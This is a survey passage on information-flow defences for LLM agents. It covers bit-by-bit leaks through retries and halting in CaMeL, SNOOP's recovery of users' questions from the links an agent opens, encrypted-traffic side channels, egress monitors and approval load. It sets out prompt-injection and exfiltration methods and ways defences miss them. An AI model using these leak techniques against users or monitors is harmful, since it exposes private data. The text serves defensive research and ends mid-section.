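CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure. Each new attempt depends on error messages from earlier ones, but no labels carry over between attempts. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, so each retry can leak another bit. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this, but Garby and colleagues point out that censoring gives no formal guarantee.

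Repetition helps an attacker only if the question changes. Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, compare three small programs that all pass a termination-insensitive check:

- The first hangs whenever the secret is not zero. Running it again gives the same answer, so it never reveals more than one bit.
- The second hangs if the secret equals a number that the attacker supplies. Each run tests one candidate.
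- The third hangs if a binary digit of the attacker's choice is 1. The attacker needs only as many runs as the secret has digits.

In one test, a leak of the third kind released about one bit per second on an ordinary desktop computer, which is fast enough to reveal a credit card number in under a minute. The leaking program had passed the checks of Jif, a version of Java with information-flow control.

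A bank balance in whole dollars below $1,048,576 has 2²⁰ possible values. The answer to "is it at least $524,288?" leaves 524,288 candidates, a second question that halves the range leaves 262,144, and after 20 such questions only one is left.

To exploit CaMeL's loop, an outsider must control what each attempt tests, which is hard to do through a planted email because the planner that writes the new attempt never reads untrusted text. The danger is greater when the plan compares private data with something in a stranger's message and the stranger can send many messages. Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy for this combination rejects any loop whose condition depends on data that is both secret and attacker-controlled, and limits the total leak over any number of runs to one bit beyond what the policy releases. Agent labels already record both secrecy and trust, so a designer could adopt the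 same test. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) takes a similar approach, using the theory of declassification to control leaks through whether a program proceeds, including who can influence them.

Even one run can reveal more than a bit if the program produces output as it runs. Askarov and colleagues describe a program that counts upwards, publishes each number, and hangs when it reaches the secret. An observer can work out the secret from the last number published, and a crash would reveal it in the same way. The check allows the output because the counting loop has a public condition, and it allows the branch that compares the number with the secret because that branch writes nothing. In their experiment, a variant that stored the numbers in shared memory revealed a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. They estimated that a 50-bit credit card number would take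 about eighteen and a half days, and considered a 128-bit encryption key out of reach.

They also proved that a single run can do no better than this kind of counting. Under termination-insensitive noninterference, a deterministic program with given public inputs publishes the same sequence whatever the secret is, and the secret determines only where the sequence stops. So an observer who watches for up to *t* outputs can distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases. With 2ᴺ equally likely secrets, the chance of guessing correctly is at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ. For the 20-bit balance and 100 web requests, that is 101 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 10,000. The bound is weak for a secret with few possible values.

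| What the attacker can do | Cost of finding a balance below 1,048,576 |
|---|---|
| Repeat one fixed yes/no question | Never succeeds in general, since the total is one bit |
| Guess one exact balance per run | Up to 1,048,575 runs |
| Halve the remaining candidates in each run | 20 runs |
| Watch one run that counts in public | 1 run with up to 1,048,576 outputs |

An agent that made one web request per second would need up to 12 days for the last of these, so the retry loop is the more practical worry for agents.

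### What LLMbda's theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues prove a version of termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in LLMbda, including programs in which a model writes code that the interpreter then runs. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results instead of making the usual comparison of two runs with different secrets.

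Suppose a program asks a model for "yes" or "no", which it gives with equal probability, and then halts without a result if the answer is "yes" and the balance is above 10,000:

| Balance | Result "yes" | Result "no" | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 or less | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The theorem permits this difference. A program passes if one set of probabilities, adding up to no more than 1, is at least as large as both rows for every result. Here, 0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" meets that condition. If the program always finished but answered "yes" with probability 0.9 for a high balance and 0.1 for a low one, it would fail, because any set at least as large as both rows would add up to at least 1.8.

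Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this was the wrong definition. Among finished runs in the table, "no" is certain in the first row and has an even chance in the second, even though the balance affects only whether the program halts. They took the right definition from a general method in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022).

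The definition also limits the size of the leak, measured as half the sum of the differences between two rows, leaving out the "no result" column. The leak can never exceed the average probability of getting no result, and in the example both are 0.25. A program that always finishes must therefore have identical rows, so its results leak nothing.

The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They cover the interpreter that actually calls the model. A proof about a simplified description could miss a bug in the real program. CaMeL's tracking rules are defined only in its Python code, where Garby and colleagues found further oddities. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text makes it count as trusted.

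The theorem does not rule out leaking one bit through whether a program halts, and it cannot prevent someone outside the program from running it repeatedly. It also covers only the program's final state, whereas a real agent sends emails and web requests while it is still running, which is the situation Askarov and colleagues warned about. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they model tools and data sources as part of the program, and that a developer still has to label the sources correctly and put the checks in the right tools.

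### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested whether an agent could still be usable under such strict rules by writing one in LLMbda, called Randori, and running it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Retries were the main design problem. In LLMbda an error message keeps its label, so one failed attempt on untrusted data would taint every later plan. Randori therefore tests its code on an artificial bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one. The test runs contain no real secrets, so repeating them cannot release any.

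The planner may also write endorsements into its code before it has read any outside data. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | not run | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | not run | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not run | 62.5% | 54.2% |

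Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and far more than CaMeL did with them on. The comparison used only 16 different tasks, each run three times, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more. Randori also enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The results are therefore weak evidence that sound tracking reduces task completion only slightly, but they do show that an agent with sound tracking can be useful. Endorsement accounts for some of the difference, since removing it lowered Randori's completion rate by 10 to 13 points. Three of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which is impossible without endorsement.

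The researchers then combined each task with nine attacks and ran each combination three times on each of three models, for 1,296 runs. Two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels cannot distinguish the two files, so the endorsement that the task requires also permits the attacker's payment.

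The headline figure overstates how thoroughly the defence was tested. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop it. In the 423 runs where an attack had a realistic chance, two succeeded. Even with its checks off, CaMeL resisted the attack in 138 of 141 such runs on MiMo-v2.5. The evidence that LLMbda closes Fenton's leak comes from the proof, because AgentDojo's attacks do not try to signal through a skipped assignment or a halted run.

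### Checking a plan before it runs

SPA applies strict tracking to the whole plan before it calls any tool. It checks both sides of every branch under the label of the condition, and the body of every loop under the label of the list it goes through. The verdict depends on the labels in the plan and not on the private values, so a refusal does not reveal whether a balance is above or below some threshold, as a refusal during the run could.

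SPA also has no retry loop. It calls the planner once per request, and if the check rejects the plan, the request fails. Errors during the run end the request too. A tool that fails only for certain private values can therefore still reveal one bit, but SPA does not automatically retry and reveal more.

Turning on the flow check reduced the share of tasks SPA completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The check stopped about 53% of all trials. The success rate of attacks fell from 0.4% (four of 949, all on one banking task) to zero. Most refusals came from a separate rule that forbids passing untrusted tool output to a tool that requires trusted input, so labelling the control context may account for only a small part of the drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, an agent system written in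 Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks plans in advance but keeps CaMeL's own checks while the plan runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of states and possible next steps, and a standard verification program searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. This can enforce rules about a whole run, such as "get approval before isolating a computer". CaMeL can't naturally express such rules because it checks one call at a time. The diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the search catches every violation the loop could cause, but it also blocks some safe plans in which the bad path could never occur.

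When CaMeLoT finds a violation, it describes the offending path to the planner and asks for a new plan. Girrens and Wang avoid such feedback because a planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed. CaMeLoT's feedback is much safer for privacy than CaMeL's retry loop, since no tool has yet fetched any private data for the plan. The new plan must still satisfy the same rules, so the main risk is that the rules are incomplete.

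They are incomplete for the leaks discussed here. CaMeLoT fully reproduces 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools with side effects, but it leaves the question of who may read private data to CaMeL, because the readers are often unknown until the plan runs. A branch on a private balance is therefore still CaMeL's responsibility. In a test on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and with plan repair almost entirely off, the results were:

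| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed under both systems | 42 |
| Blocked by both | 17 |
| Completed only under CaMeLoT's check | 9 |
| Completed only under CaMeL's check | 7 |
| Ran under both but did not do what the user wanted | 22 |

Checking early thus made little difference to the number of completed tasks, 51 against 49. Its main benefit was that CaMeLoT rejected the 17 doubly blocked plans before making any tool calls.

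### Leaving some leaks open

FIDES, by contrast, does not track secrets through control flow. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking copied and computed data is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. Leaving control flow untracked causes no refusals by itself, so if a user asks the agent to book a train only if she can afford it, FIDES allows the booking as long as the data in the request satisfies the policy. Under policy checks, FIDES completes on average 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These gains come from hiding data in variables and do not show how many tasks strict tracking would have prevented.

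Garby and colleagues object that the exemption is weakest where a program can use data to control which steps run. A plan can reveal an entire secret without copying any of it by testing one bit at a time and sending a fixed public message for each result.

FIDES's second exemption, for answers with few possible values, raises a similar problem. One bit is a reasonable limit for a single yes/no answer, but 20 such answers can reveal the whole bank balance. A designer who turns the exemption on therefore also needs to limit how many answers a plan can release about the same secret.

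## Leaks through web requests, timing and shared hardware

When an agent browses the web, the owner of each server it contacts can see which pages it requests. Suppose a user asks why influenza can be more dangerous to children than COVID-19. The agent finds a site with one link about clinical outcomes and another about biological mechanisms, and opens the second because that is what it needs. The request contains no private text, and the site itself published the address, but the site's owner still learns something about the question from the agent's choice. The owner can learn more if the agent follows narrower links on the next page.

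*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce SNOOP, an attack that reconstructs users' questions from the links an agent opens. The paper calls the leak a "behavioral covert channel", although nothing inside the agent has to signal on purpose. The agent does its ordinary work on a site whose owner has picked the links so that whichever one it opens reveals something about the user's question.

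The attacker in their study runs a website and can place a link to it on a page that the agent reads. The attacker does not know the user's question and cannot see the agent's traffic to other sites.

### Six signals compared

Liang and colleagues first tested which kinds of behaviour reveal the most. In each trial a page offered four topics, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and the attacker tried to identify it from a single kind of signal:

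| Signal | Trials with a usable signal | Correct when there was one | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Whether it makes a request | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 |
| How many requests it makes | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 |
| The order of its requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| How much data it requests | 41.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 |
| When it makes a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 1.6 |

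Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so even timing reveals something. But caching changes the number of requests, parallel fetching changes their order, and network delays make their timing less precise. The agent's choice of link depends much more directly on what it needs.

Identifying one of four equally likely topics takes 2 bits of information. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three topics, the choice of link conveys about 1.6 of those bits and timing about 0.4.

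Offering more links does not help the attacker. With 16 distinct topics, accuracy fell to 50%, or about 1 bit out of a possible 4 by the same calculation. With 16 overlapping topics, it fell to 13%. SNOOP therefore narrows the possibilities in stages, from broad subjects to specific ones. When the target was four levels deep, the staged search found it 49% of the time, compared with 14% for a single attempt.

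### Recovering questions and profiles

The main experiment tested two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. Each ran with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents responded to 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns of dialogue in which 26 fictional users discussed topics such as their health or choice of university.

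For each question, the researchers listed up to five main concepts and compared them with the concepts in SNOOP's reconstruction, giving half credit for near matches. They report F1, which combines precision (how much of the reconstruction is right) with recall (how much of the original it contains). SNOOP averaged 0.89 on the forum questions and 0.79 on the dialogue turns. It also reconstructed profiles of the fictional users, including their location and occupation, with an F1 of 0.80. It needed about six requests per question.

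These scores measure whether SNOOP found the right subjects, not the user's exact words. The scores for questions also leave out runs that gave the attacker nothing to decode, which were 6% of runs on the forum questions and 17% on the dialogues. F1 on the forum questions also varied by subject, with 0.93 for finance and 0.63 for technology.

A language model writes SNOOP's reconstructions, so it might have produced plausible questions without much evidence. Liang and colleagues tested this with Codex and GPT-5.5, this time counting failed runs as zero. On the forum questions, SNOOP scored 0.81 with the agent's real choices, 0.10 with random choices, and 0.13 when given only the general subject area. The information therefore came from what the agent chose to open.

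It is less clear how often such an attack would succeed on the open web. The agents browsed a stored copy of about 42,000 pages, and the researchers placed their link on 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in trial runs. A real attacker would have to get a link onto pages that the victim's agent happens to read. The results show how much an agent reveals once it encounters such a link. The user would have little reason to notice the attack. With Codex and GPT-5.5, the agent's answers covered 87% of the concepts in the forum's accepted answers, compared with 93% without it.

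### Why FIDES did not stop it

Liang and colleagues also tried four defences: Spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as untrusted in the model's prompt; Firewalls, which filters what goes into and comes out of tools; Task Shield, which checks that each tool call serves the user's task; and FIDES. None reduced F1 by more than 0.03.

The first three results are unsurprising because opening a relevant link serves the task and the request contains nothing secret. FIDES is more interesting because its labels are partly meant to keep private data from outsiders.

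FIDES normally labels the user's messages as public and trusted, so a web request that depends on the user's question doesn't break any confidentiality rule. For this test, Liang and colleagues labelled the question and other private context as confidential, labelled retrieved content as untrusted, and had FIDES check outgoing tool calls against those labels. They do not state the rule FIDES used to allow or block web requests.

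Under the policies that Costa and colleagues published for FIDES, once an agent has read both the confidential question and an untrusted page, its next request should inherit both labels. That request violates the trusted-action policy, and it also violates the permitted-flow policy if the website isn't allowed to receive the question. But the agents kept browsing, and the attacker got a usable signal in 92% of runs on the forum questions. The policy in the test must therefore have exempted web requests or checked only part of the context.

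FIDES's definitions allow for the second explanation. Permitted flow tests the labels on a call's arguments, but not the label on the decision to make the call. If the agent stores a link in a variable and passes it on unchanged, the link keeps the public label of the page it came from. The call then passes the check, even though the confidential question determined which link the agent picked. This is an implicit flow, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions.

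Under either explanation, the result comes from a policy that lets web requests depend on private context. Information-flow control can represent this leak. Strict tracking would label the decision as confidential and refuse the request.

However, such a rule would also stop the agent from doing its job. To research a confidential question, the agent has to choose pages based on that question, and a useful request carries the same labels whether or not the site's owner is trying to learn from it. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for much the same reason. It would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read secrets.

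A user who asks for web research therefore has to accept that websites will learn something about the question. A designer can still protect other data, such as the user's emails, by planning the research in a separate context that contains only the question. This separation would do less to prevent profiling, because SNOOP builds profiles from a series of questions.

### Fetching the same pages whatever the question

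Another remedy is to stop the agent's requests from depending on private data. Suppose an agent always downloads the same 30 exchange rates and then picks out the user's currency on its own machine. The website receives the same requests whatever the currency is, so the choice of page reveals zero bits. Lampson's customer, who decided in advance what a program could put on its bill, relied on the same principle.

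Web research is harder because nobody knows in advance which pages will matter. Liang and colleagues propose an approximation, Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval (SOR). When the agent reaches a page, SOR downloads everything the page links to, regardless of the question, and the agent chooses among the local copies. If the agent needs something else, SOR mixes that request with randomly selected ones and sends the batch in random order.

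SOR cut SNOOP's F1 from 0.89 to 0.39 on the forum questions and from 0.80 to 0.39 on profiles. Nearly all of the drop was in precision:

| | Precision before | Precision with SOR | Recall before | Recall with SOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| User profiles | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The attacker still recovers almost every true item about the user, mixed with more than twice as many false ones. An attacker who can rule out the false items using other knowledge will learn more than you would expect from an F1 of 0.39.

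SOR also protects less completely than a fixed set of pages would. The agent's route to the first page still depends on the question, and later batches still contain the pages it needs. The random requests change from batch to batch while the user's interests persist, so an attacker who knew about SOR and watched for long enough might be able to tell the real requests from the random ones.

The main drawback is extra traffic. Page downloads rose from 6.5 to 27.9 per forum question and from 5.9 to 26.4 per dialogue turn. Downloading the extra pages requires no model calls, but the agents used 10 to 30% more tokens overall, and model running time rose by about 30%.

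### What a network provider can see

A website's owner sees only the requests that reach that site. An internet provider or office network can see every request sent through it, but less of each one. Encryption hides a page's contents and full address but usually not the site's name, and a series of site names can reveal a lot.

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that people run on their own machines, often for privacy. Such an agent visited 70 to 140 different sites in a short time to answer a single question. A language model used the site names and the timing of the visits to recover over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the user's prompt. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the visits.

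Running the agent locally keeps the prompt away from a model provider but exposes the browsing to the local network. If the agent runs in a company's data centre, the user's internet provider does not see those visits. The study assumes the user has no VPN and that site names are visible, so a VPN or encrypted name lookups would weaken the attack.

This kind of attack also works better on some tasks than others. When Liang and colleagues ran it on their own data, it identified broad subject groups with an F1 of 0.73 on the forum questions but only 0.08 on the dialogues.

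Jeong and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One adds decoy searches, including searches for invented people. The other steers the agent towards general-purpose sites or the model's own knowledge, so that it visits fewer revealing sites. On average these defences made the attack 29% less effective, with little effect on the quality of the agent's work.

### Sizes and timing of encrypted messages

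Someone observing the encrypted connection between a user and a model can learn about the model's answers from the lengths of the messages. Chat services usually send an answer a few characters at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the characters but adds only a roughly constant amount to each message's length, so the observer can estimate the length of each piece. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%.

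The timing of a model's output can also leak information. Many services speed up their responses with speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several words ahead and the main model checks them. Predictable text then arrives in larger bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model's output varied little, accuracy was above 75% for all four versions of speculative decoding tested. With more varied output, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

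In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 commercial models for Microsoft. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 ways, mixed these questions with up to 11,716 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions using message sizes and timing. On a scale where 100% means perfect detection, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave 64%.

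McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one question in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find a fifth of those questions with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the test used at most 11,716 ordinary questions, too few to show that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000. At that rate, only about one flagged question in six would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. However, their classifiers improved with more training data, and they did not test longer conversations, which might reveal more.

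Agents leave similar traces. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifiers achieved these results:

| What the observer tries to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
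| Which model answered | 10 | 97.7% |
| What kind of prompt the user sent | 6 | 76.7% |
| What task a group of agents was doing | 10 | up to 90.7% |

The observer could still detect the tasks from the traffic of just one agent in the group. However, the observer knew all the possible answers in advance and had labelled examples of each. The agents also shared one small model on a local server, so their traffic was cleaner than it would be on the internet. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites another system, AgentPrint, that achieved an F1 of 0.866 in identifying which agent produced a recording. It notes that such methods need access to the network and separate training for each agent and provider, and give only probable answers.

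An observer who shares hardware with the agent may not need network traffic. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that shared hardware can reveal a confidential agent setting, and that moving the setting outside the model suppressed the signal. Cloud services can also leak through shared memory. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work on services that store recently processed prompts to save time. Another customer can sometimes infer a stored prompt because a similar one gets a faster response.

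### Why labels miss these signals

The policy check tests labels attached to data inside the agent's program. It can't test the length of an encrypted message, because that length is set only when the program or the model provider's server sends the message, and no variable in the plan holds it. The same is true of the delay between two messages and the load on a processor.

The check also runs only on tool calls, but the traffic that McDonald and Bar Or analysed comes from the model's answer to the user. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot directly observe exchanges with the model, and they exclude timing and packet length from their guarantee. Stricter tracking inside the interpreter would not prevent this leak, because an agent could satisfy every rule about where its data may go and still reveal the topic of a conversation through the lengths of the messages.

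Site names are a partial exception, because a policy can treat a visit to a website as a disclosure to the network provider as well as to the site's owner. A research agent must then again either reveal something or not browse.

### Padding, batching and decoy messages

The remedies for traffic analysis change the traffic itself. Padding adds random text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. Batching sends several tokens, which are words or parts of words, in one message. A service can also send fake messages between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, using the same detection score as before:

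| Remedy | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in chunks |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Even small reductions like these may matter a great deal when the topic is rare, because a slight rise in false alarms can hide the few real matches. McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably made current versions of the attack impractical, but warned that better attacks could change this.

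GPT-4o mini was an unusually hard case for batching. Batching removed most of the risk for the other models in the simulations, but it is unreliable as a general defence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 84% on it.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, and Paganini reports in *AI chat privacy at risk* that Mistral added something similar. The published measurements predate these fixes, so they do not show how much those services leak now.

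For stronger protection, a service can send messages of equal size at a fixed interval, using filler when it has nothing to send. An observer then learns almost nothing from message sizes or timing, but the filler wastes bandwidth and text that is ready early has to wait. The observer can still see when a conversation starts and ends unless the service sends filler all the time.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

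A monitor on outgoing traffic can also restrict what a compromised agent sends. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes one that every outgoing message must pass through. The monitor rewrites text into a standard form to destroy hidden codes, such as invisible characters or unusual spacing. It also estimates how many bits each message could still hide and deducts them from a budget for that destination.

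If the budget holds at most *B* bits and refills at *r* bits a day, a destination can receive at most *B* + *rT* hidden bits in *T* days, as long as the estimates are right. With a 4-bit budget that refills at one bit a day, a 20-bit bank balance would take at least 16 days to leak. A lower refill rate protects more but delays or blocks more legitimate messages that look suspicious.

To limit timing leaks, Metere's monitor can delay messages randomly or release them on a fixed schedule. Random delays add less overhead but only reduce the leak, because an observer can average them out over many messages. A fixed schedule makes the interval between messages independent of what the agent is doing. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending a message.

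In Metere's tests, the monitor eliminated the hidden capacity of every channel except the average brightness of images, whose capacity it could only limit. But Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, wrote both the monitor and the 15 test encodings, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle other encodings.

A monitor that looks for hidden codes would also find little in SNOOP's traffic, since the addresses are ordinary links. A cap on the number of requests would help more. If each page offers four links and the agent may open at most two pages on a site, there are 21 possible outcomes, including opening none, so the choices reveal at most 4.4 bits. The cap has to cover all sites together, because otherwise an attacker with several domains could get up to 4.4 bits from each. It would also interfere with legitimate work, such as reading a long technical manual.

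Limiting where an agent may connect is simpler and can be effective against cruder attacks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on a small Qwen model in 480 runs, using malicious web pages that told it to send private data to an outside server. About 89% of the attacks succeeded, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of those. Splitting the data across several requests defeated filters that examined one request at a time. A list of permitted domains was considerably more effective than defences in the prompt, which helped little.

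Such a list would stop SNOOP from drawing the agent to an unlisted site, though it would not hide the agent's visits from a network provider. It suits an agent that needs only a few known services. A research agent constantly comes across unlisted sites, and somebody has to decide whether it may connect to each one.

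## Why these systems have to ask the user

The rules cannot settle some data flows, such as those involving an unlisted website, so the system has to either refuse them or ask the user.

Refusing is safe but prevents a lot of useful work. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a label-tracking command-line shell for agents. On a set of office tasks, its agent completed 88.2% of runs when someone could approve blocked actions and 58.8% when nobody could. The legitimate actions that a check blocks fall into four groups.

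### Unknown recipients

Suppose a user asks her agent to send last year's receipts to her new accountant, whose address is in an email. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the agent can write to a known, trusted address without asking, but may have to ask her before writing to an unknown one. As with Bob's document, the system cannot use the labels to tell the real address from an impostor's.

If the user approves the address and the system remembers it, later emails to the accountant need no prompt. A list of known recipients can reduce these prompts, but somebody has to maintain it, and new contacts won't be on it at first.

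### Steps that come from untrusted text

A user might ask her agent to do whatever the school's email about a class trip requires. The agent has to read the email to learn that it should pay a deposit, return a form and add a date to the calendar. Reading the email taints the agent's context, so the payment needs her approval.

Researchers call such a task data-dependent, because the agent must look at untrusted or private data to choose the right tool calls. Forwarding the same email to the user's partner is data-independent, since the agent can do it without reading the message.

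### Labels that have spread too far

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task in which an agent must confirm that an employee's personnel record is on file and then email a routine update to the whole company. After the agent reads the record, everything it writes carries the record's short list of permitted readers. The update contains nothing from the record, but a check on its recipients still blocks it. *APPA* proves that no further reads can clear such a refusal.

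Coarse tracking makes this worse. Kim and colleagues' shell, FLOWSH, treats a file as fully read as soon as a command opens it, and gives everything from one website the same label. If a command writes a harmless file and then opens a secret one, FLOWSH treats the harmless file as secret too.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) tested whether better system design could prevent this label creep. Without running any language model, they simulated teams of agents that pass labelled data to one another, and counted the tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. As tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls, ordinary arrangements of agents fell further behind the best possible one. Letting agents communicate directly and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped, but no arrangement stopped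 the spread. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. Their simulation does not show how many prompts a user would get, since a policy may permit many calls that carry a sensitive label.

### Releases that depend on the situation

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* points out that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and their relationship to the data's owner. For example, a user's agent may need to tell her manager about her knee operation when she is arranging sick leave, but not when the manager asks why she missed a team lunch.

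Both messages would send the same fact to the same person, so a list of permitted readers would either allow both or block both, depending on whether it includes the manager. The user can supply the accountant's missing address once, but the right answer about the manager changes from one message to the next.

### Which tasks cause prompts

Handling private data or reading a stranger's text is often not enough to cause a prompt. Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol and grouped the results by the data each task needed:

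| Data the task needs | Approvals per completed task | Runs completed with an approver | Runs completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted, some of it secret | 0 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Some untrusted, all public | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted, some secret | 2.48 | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

This pattern follows from FLOWSH's rule for outgoing requests, which allows a request if it is either a trusted action or a permitted flow. A request based only on trusted data meets the first condition, and one based only on public data meets the second, so a request can fail the rule only if it uses both untrusted and secret data. That combination is common in office work and occurred in nine of the 17 tasks.

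### Counting the interruptions

Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures of how much an agent relies on its user. Let *v*(*i*) be the number of times the agent needs a person's approval or endorsement during task *i*, and let *n* be the number of tasks it attempts. "HITL" stands for "human in the loop".

HITL load = the sum of *v*(*i*) over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v*(*i*) ≤ *k*) / *n*

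TCR@*k* is the task completion rate when the user will step in at most *k* times per task. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited help.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three of them, with 0, 1 and 10 interventions, and fails the fourth after 6. Its HITL load is 0 + 1 + 10 = 11. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@10 is 75%.

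The 6 interventions on the failed task do not count towards the load. Kolluri and colleagues exclude failed tasks because their agents often repeated blocked actions without progress, and they expect a real user would soon stop such a run. But the user would still see some of those prompts. An agent that fails the tasks needing the most approvals also gets a lower load, so the load is only meaningful alongside the completion rate.

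### One endorsement or ten approvals

The task with 10 interventions could be an example from Kolluri and colleagues, in which a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each needing a tool call that requires a trusted context. If the agent simply reads the email, the user has to approve all ten calls.

The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If she agrees, the agent carries out all ten items without asking again. In the four-task example, this would lower the load from 11 to 2 and raise TCR@1 from 50% to 75%.

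Endorsing an email takes one intervention from the user, while reading it without endorsement takes one for each later call that would then need approval. Endorsement therefore reduces the number of interventions only if there are at least two such calls. In one of Kolluri and colleagues' test runs, the user wanted a summary of her appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent read the relevant email without asking for endorsement because it only had to report the answer, and the task needed no interventions.

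Endorsing an email with ten items once takes more than a tenth of the work of approving each action separately, because the user has to check the whole email. If she misses an eleventh, malicious item, the agent will carry it out without another prompt. Separate approvals would show her that action by itself.

Approving each call separately can require a user to check details she never asked about. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of her bank balance. If she has to confirm every call, she must check the balance the bank returned and then the payment the agent calculated. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load counts interruptions, not the time or attention each one takes.

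### PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo

PRUDENTIA, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to minimise these interruptions. It uses the same label tracking and policy checks as FIDES, but it also tells the planner which tools need a trusted context and prompts it to write a plan before opening a variable that hides untrusted data. The planner can then use the hidden data without reading it, request endorsement, or open the variable, after which later calls may need approval.

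The researchers compared PRUDENTIA with three other agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential action. "Basic flow control" is the same agent with labels, and it asks only when a call fails its check. FIDES also hides untrusted data in variables. Each cell gives the HITL load, followed by the completion rate with unlimited approvals:

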